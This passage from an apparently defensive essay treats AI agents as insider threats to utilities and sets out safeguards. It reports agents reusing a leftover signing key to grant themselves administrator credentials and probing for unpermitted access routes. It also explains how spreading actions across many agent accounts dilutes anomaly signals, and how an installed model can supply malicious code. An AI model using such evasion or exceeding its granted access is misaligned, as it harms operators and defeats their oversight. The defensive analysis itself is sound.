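Volt Typhoon had to steal passwords, but an AI agent that a utility uses to manage its servers has valid credentials from the start. The utility's baseline of normal activity also soon includes the agent's routine work. If the agent were misaligned, it could skip the stages of an intrusion in which defenders have the best chance of noticing an outsider.

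AI can also help human intruders live off the land. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, point out that many computers will soon have a language model installed, and an intruder could use it like any other built-in tool. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they wrote a script that contained no working malicious code and used a model already on the machine to supply it. An antivirus program looking for known malicious code in the script would have found little to match. The intruder still has to bring the script, and this small demonstration didn't test whether real security products would catch it. The researchers recommend logging these models' prompts and outputs, and switching off code-writing for users who don't need it. They also warn against installing models that have had their safety training removed, because an intruder could use them without having to get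 around refusals.

Waiting is easier for an AI than for a hacking group. People need salaries and may change jobs during a five-year operation, while software can wait indefinitely if it keeps running. Most of today's agents stop when their task ends, but they can leave behind material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials, so they didn't need to keep any program of their own on the machine.

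Many copies of an AI can also be both fast and inconspicuous. Suppose an intruder needs to open 100 files in a day, and the number of files each account normally opens has a standard deviation of 2 a day. If one account opened them all, the signal would be 50 standard deviations. If 25 agents with separate accounts opened 4 each, each account's signal would be only 2. A human intruder could use 25 stolen accounts in the same way, but would have to operate them all. The defender can add the accounts together, which gives a signal of 100 / (2 × √25) = 10.

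On the other hand, more copies mean more chances for one to make a mistake. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of getting caught, the chance that defenders catch at least one is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Some copies may also refuse to take part. One of OpenAI's agents identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, according to the full report as quoted in the LessWrong discussion.

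An AI also loses more by being discovered if its developer controls every copy. Defenders have to remove a human intruder's stolen accounts one at a time, but OpenAI could withdraw the model behind most of the attack everywhere at once. The company reported shutting down the whole family of models by 23 July, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded or stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

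This gives a misaligned AI more to lose if it is caught, so under the timing model it should be more cautious. A LessWrong reader worried that OpenAI's response would mainly teach future models not to get caught. That is possible if later models learn about the incident from their training data, but leaving a model in use after such an attack would be hard to justify.

An AI may also know a lot about the defences. Much security advice is public, so it could be in the AI's training data, and a company may ask the AI to write detection rules or review alerts. A state hacker usually has to study a target from outside to learn as much.

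### Protecting critical systems from AI agents

A utility that gives an AI agent access to its network should treat the agent as an insider, someone with valid credentials who might misuse them. Each agent needs its own account, so that the logs show which one did what. But monitoring insiders depends on knowing how they usually behave, and an agent's behaviour can change with every new model or instruction. Agents also take many actions, and at 7,000 a day, roughly the rate of the Hugging Face attack, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% would raise seven false alarms a day. That would be a heavy load for the water company's only administrator. It would be more practical to give the agent a job so narrow that any action outside it deserves attention.

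An agent should therefore have only the rights its current task requires, and lose them when the task ends. An agent that writes the water company's maintenance reports could read data from the pumps but not send them commands. Expiring rights may encourage a misaligned AI to act early, but that matters less if the rights are too narrow for it to do much damage. These limits also achieve little if the agent can reach the system that issues credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

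More seriously, tight limits can provoke the behaviour they are meant to contain. OpenAI's agents looked for other routes partly because they couldn't do their tasks by the permitted one. Broader access rights would have prevented some of that probing but allowed more damage. A better response is to let agents report without penalty that a task is impossible, and to investigate when one keeps requesting access it doesn't have.

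Irreversible actions need approval from a person or system the agent can't influence. At a power company, these actions might include disabling protective relays, deleting backups or changing a safety system. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But a reviewer from the same model family may be too lenient. When Wijk and colleagues used an AI to analyse one transcript, the AI didn't make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. A model from another company would be more independent, and a physical limit on what a pump or breaker can do would be even more so.

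Approval also takes time, which operators may not have in an emergency. People who approve a hundred requests a day soon stop reading them, and even a careful reviewer could approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together cause damage. The list of actions that need approval should be short, and staff should be able to operate the equipment by hand if the agent or its reviewer fails.

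Defenders also shouldn't rely only on noisy activity to detect intrusions. Anthropic found its incidents, which the victims had missed, by reading old transcripts. Operators could review a random sample of each agent's transcripts and plant fake passwords that no legitimate task requires.

A fair objection is that noise has the best record of any warning sign so far. OpenAI's agents set off three alerts, and a small utility would probably gain more from responding properly to alerts than from searching for a silent AI that may not exist. Thorough searches are also expensive. One reader on LessWrong noted that the METR investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts. At that price, Anthropic's review would have cost over $40 million. But Anthropic found its three incidents within two days of starting, so a quick first pass can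 find some cases without a full investigation of every run.

For a small utility, the first step is to decide who may stop an agent when an alert arrives. That person should be able to stop it before anyone knows whether the activity is harmless. OpenAI's staff had a correct explanation for the alert on 27 June, but they still left the agents running.
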